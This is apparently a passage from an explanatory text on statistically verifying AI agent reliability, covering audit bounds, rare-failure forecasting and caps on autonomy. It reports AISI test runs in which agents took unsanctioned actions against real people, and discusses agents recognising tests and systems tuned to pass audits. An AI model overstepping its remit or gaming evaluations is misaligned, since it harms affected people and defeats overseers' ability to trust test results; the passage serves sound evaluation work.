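Suppose the shop uses an assessor to decide which requests the agent can settle without a clerk, and requires that at most 1% of these cleared requests go wrong. The failures that count here are surprises, because the assessor forecast success. An auditor checks $n$ cleared requests and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

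$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 clean audits, the bound is 1%. The shop has just met its requirement, but at 10,000 cleared requests a day the same evidence is compatible with 100 failures a day. A stricter limit, or a failure during the audit, makes the test longer:

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Audits needed to show a rate below 1% | Audits needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
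|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775 | 78,000 |

The short test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on 0.5% of cleared requests has half the failure rate the shop allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits without a failure. Even an agent with a 0.1% failure rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. If the shop runs 775 audits and allows up to three failures, the 0.1% agent passes 99% of the time and the 0.5% agent passes 46% of the time. The shop has to choose the rule in advance, because an auditor who keeps going until the agent passes no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

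The bound also relies on the auditor noticing every failure. If she spots only half of them, the bound from 300 apparently clean audits rises to 2%. If the 300 runs are five repeats each of 60 requests, and an agent that fails a request always fails it, she has only 60 independent observations and the bound is 5%. Weekday audits, however many there are, don't show how often the agent will fail during the sale weekend.

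A required level can also apply to the forecast score. Suppose the shop requires a Brier score below 0.08 and measures 0.075. If the squared errors of single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.15, the auditor needs about 2,400 requests to show with 95% confidence that the true score meets the limit. Meeting the limit would be little evidence about rare failures, though, because serious failures that occur once in 10,000 requests can add at most 0.0001 to the score.

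### The rates that aviation and industry demand

ICRC (2019) pointed out that industry standards for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars set stringent requirements for predictability and reliability. Some of the limits that safety engineers use are far below anything a tester could confirm by counting:

| Kind of failure | Highest accepted rate | Hours without failure needed for 95% confidence |
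|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failure of an industrial safety function, least strict level | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 (34 years) |
| The same, strictest level | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million (34,000 years) |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion (342,000 years) |

A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly ten hours a day would need about 820 years to reach the last figure. Manufacturers therefore argue from the design. If an aircraft has two separate control systems and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, provided that the failures are independent. The result depends heavily on that condition. If just 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, such as a shared power supply, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, roughly a thousand times as often.

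This is a serious obstacle for AI. A shop could have a second language model check the first, but the two may have learned from much of the same text and misread the same receipt, as the clerk and the agent did earlier. Measuring how often they fail together would again require counting rare events. The three rates in the table also apply to narrowly defined failures, but an agent can fail in ways nobody has listed.

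### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

An evaluator can estimate the chance of a rare failure in a language model by extrapolating from the most extreme results observed so far, much as hydrologists estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. She doesn't have to wait for a failure, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. She can calculate the chance that it will write a particular forbidden sentence by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. For example, five tokens with a 10% chance each have a joint chance of 1 in 100,000.

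She does this for a sample of requests. Most will carry almost no risk, and a few will carry much more, so what matters at scale is how risky the worst request will be among the many that she hasn't seen. Suppose her sample shows this pattern:

| Requests | Highest risk on any single request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 (forecast) |

The forecast assumes that the highest risk keeps rising tenfold with every hundredfold increase in requests. At that rate the risk would reach 100% at 10 billion requests and exceed 100% after that, which is impossible, so an evaluator who wants to forecast further ahead needs a curve that flattens.

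Small errors also grow in the forecast. If the worst of her 10,000 requests happened to have a risk of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, she would see a fivefold rise rather than the true tenfold rise. Her forecast for a million requests would be 1 in 400, four times too low. An evaluator can check for this by holding back part of her data. She fits the curve to 1,000 requests, forecasts the worst of 100,000, and compares the forecast with the result.

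The method works best for a short output that the evaluator can write down in advance. A refund agent can approve a fraudulent claim in hundreds of phrasings, and its decision may depend on pages of reasoning and on a customer's replies. For such an agent, the evaluator usually has to estimate each request's risk by running it repeatedly, and failures may again be too rare to appear in those runs.

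### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents built on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. That is 8% of the runs, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent.

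The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind, so the interval understates the real uncertainty. The rate also differed widely between models. AISI's figures imply that nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such runs in 44 attempts, which by the 3/n rule still allows a rate as high as about 7%.

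None of these rates applies to normal use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, although this does not explain every case. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents recognised that they were acting in the real world, so test recognition could have raised or lowered the count.

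The result is still useful as evidence against a claim that these agents would stay within bounds in at least 99% of runs under these conditions. At that rate, about one violation would be expected, but there were 10. AISI had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

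### Measuring severity separately

The 10 runs contained 19 separate actions, most of them from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. An evaluator could fairly report 10 runs, 19 actions or a handful of episodes, but none of these counts would measure how much harm was at stake. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but the most serious attempt failed only because people were vigilant, and AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow. Severity would be close to zero if measured by actual damage and high if measured by what could plausibly have happened, so a report has to state which measure it uses.

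At the refund desk, two agents that each make 100 errors in 10,000 requests can differ enormously in cost:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 of €20 each | 99 of €5 each and one of €50,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Total loss | €2,000 | €50,495 |

Average loss distinguishes them only if the test happens to include the €50,000 error. An agent that makes this error once in 10,000 requests has a 97% chance of getting through 300 audits without making it. Aviation handles this by setting a separate limit for each class of failure, with lower rates for worse outcomes. The shop could likewise allow small errors on 1% of requests and errors above €1,000 on 0.001%. Confirming the second limit would take 300,000 audits with no error above €1,000.

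Stopping the agent from paying more than €200 without a clerk's approval would be much cheaper. If the payment software enforces the cap, the shop knows the largest single loss without having to forecast the agent's behaviour. Under the ban in the December draft, the user of a weapon must be able both to anticipate its effects and to limit them. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own tests, and now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may go beyond its remit and restrict in advance how far it can go.

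A cap limits the size of each loss but not the number of losses. A thousand wrong refunds of €199 would cost more than the one of €50,000, so the shop would also need a daily limit on total refunds.

### Passing the test without improving the system

When a system must meet a required level before it can be sold or deployed, developers have a reason to focus on passing the test, and the simplest way to pass is to keep retaking it. If the test requires 300 audits without a failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing. But if its developer makes ten trivial changes and tests each version afresh, the chance that at least one version passes is 40%. A regulator can counter this by recording every attempt and requiring more clean audits. To keep the total risk of wrongly passing such an agent at 5% over ten attempts, it would have to require about 530 clean audits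 per attempt.

A developer can also change which cases count. If the limit applies only to requests that the agent settles by itself, the agent can pass by sending all but the easiest tenth to a clerk. The requirement then needs a second part, such as a minimum share of requests that the agent settles. But each addition gives the developer something else to optimize. With a minimum share of 60%, the agent may settle exactly 60% and hand over some requests that it could have settled well.

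Poorly chosen definitions can also let a bad agent pass. If the seller decides what counts as a failure, it can relabel a wrong refusal as a "request for more information". And if the required level applies to clerks' forecasts of the agent's proposals, an agent that refuses every claim will pass because its proposals are easy to forecast.

Keeping the level secret would prevent some of this, but honest developers would not know what they had to achieve. A better compromise is to publish the level and the definitions but keep the test requests secret and use new ones for each attempt. That doesn't help if the agent behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, so the regulator would also have to audit real use after approval. If a system was tuned to the test, its audited rate should differ from its approved rate, though an ordinary change in customers can also cause a difference.

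### Stricter levels for more autonomous systems

The shop can accept more errors from the agent if a clerk catches some of them. Suppose it wants at most 1% of final decisions to be wrong, and the clerk never overrules a correct proposal. Without the clerk, the agent's own error rate can be at most 1%. That limit rises to 1.7% if she catches 40% of the agent's errors, and to 5% if she catches 80%. A weak checker therefore justifies only a slightly higher limit than no checker, and a rule that relaxes the requirement whenever "a human is in the loop" would often relax it too far.

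The required failure rate also depends on how long the agent runs before someone can step in. If a manager checks its work after every 20 requests, a failure rate of 1% means an average of 0.2 errors between checks. If she checks after every 1,000, it means 10. To get back to 0.2, the agent would need a failure rate of 0.02%, and showing that would take 15,000 audits without an error instead of 300. More autonomy therefore raises both the required level and the number of audits needed to show that the agent meets it.

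The December draft on weapons would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over ten attacks and 63% over 100. Limiting the number of attacks can therefore partly substitute for a lower failure rate. The draft would also bar the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use. Without that rule, the weapon in the field might differ from the one that was tested.

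Autonomy is only a rough guide to how strict a required level should be. A thermostat runs for years without supervision and needs no elaborate proof, while a system that only suggests drug doses can do great harm if a tired doctor accepts every suggestion. The level should depend more on how much damage the system can do before somebody is able and likely to stop it.

### Predictable to the operator and to the adversary

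Most metrics in this field improve as a system becomes easier to forecast, regardless of who benefits. The clerk who noticed that the agent pays every claim under €40 can forecast all its proposals, but so can a fraudster, who will repeatedly claim €39. An enemy who can anticipate an autonomous weapon may likewise avoid it or lure it into attacking the wrong target.

Randomness can help. Suppose the agent sends a share $q$ of small claims for a thorough check. A fraudster gains €39 if his claim escapes the check and loses €200 if it doesn't. Fraud stops paying when

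$$200\,q>39\,(1-q),$$

which means when the shop checks more than about 16% of claims. At 17%, neither the fraudster nor the clerk can tell which claim is next, though the clerk can still plan for the total number of checks. If the agent picks the claims by a secret rule based on their numbers, and the shop tells the clerk the rule, she can forecast every check and the fraudster still can't. The advantage lasts until somebody leaks the rule or works it out from enough claims.

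Proving that a system meets the required level conflicts with keeping its details secret, because an outside auditor needs to know where the system works and where it fails, which is the information an attacker would want most. The December draft encourages states to exchange practices for the legal review of these weapons while making allowance for national security and commercial secrets, so an outsider may have to take some of the evidence on trust.

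The draft also suggests a better way to write the requirement, which is to specify who must be able to make the predictions. It requires that weapons have effects that "those responsible for their use" can anticipate, and it doesn't include the enemy. The shop could measure both sides by having a clerk and a hired fraud investigator forecast the same 500 proposals. The investigator would know only what customers can find out. A Brier score of 0.05 for the clerk and 0.20 for the investigator would be better for the shop than 0.05 for both.
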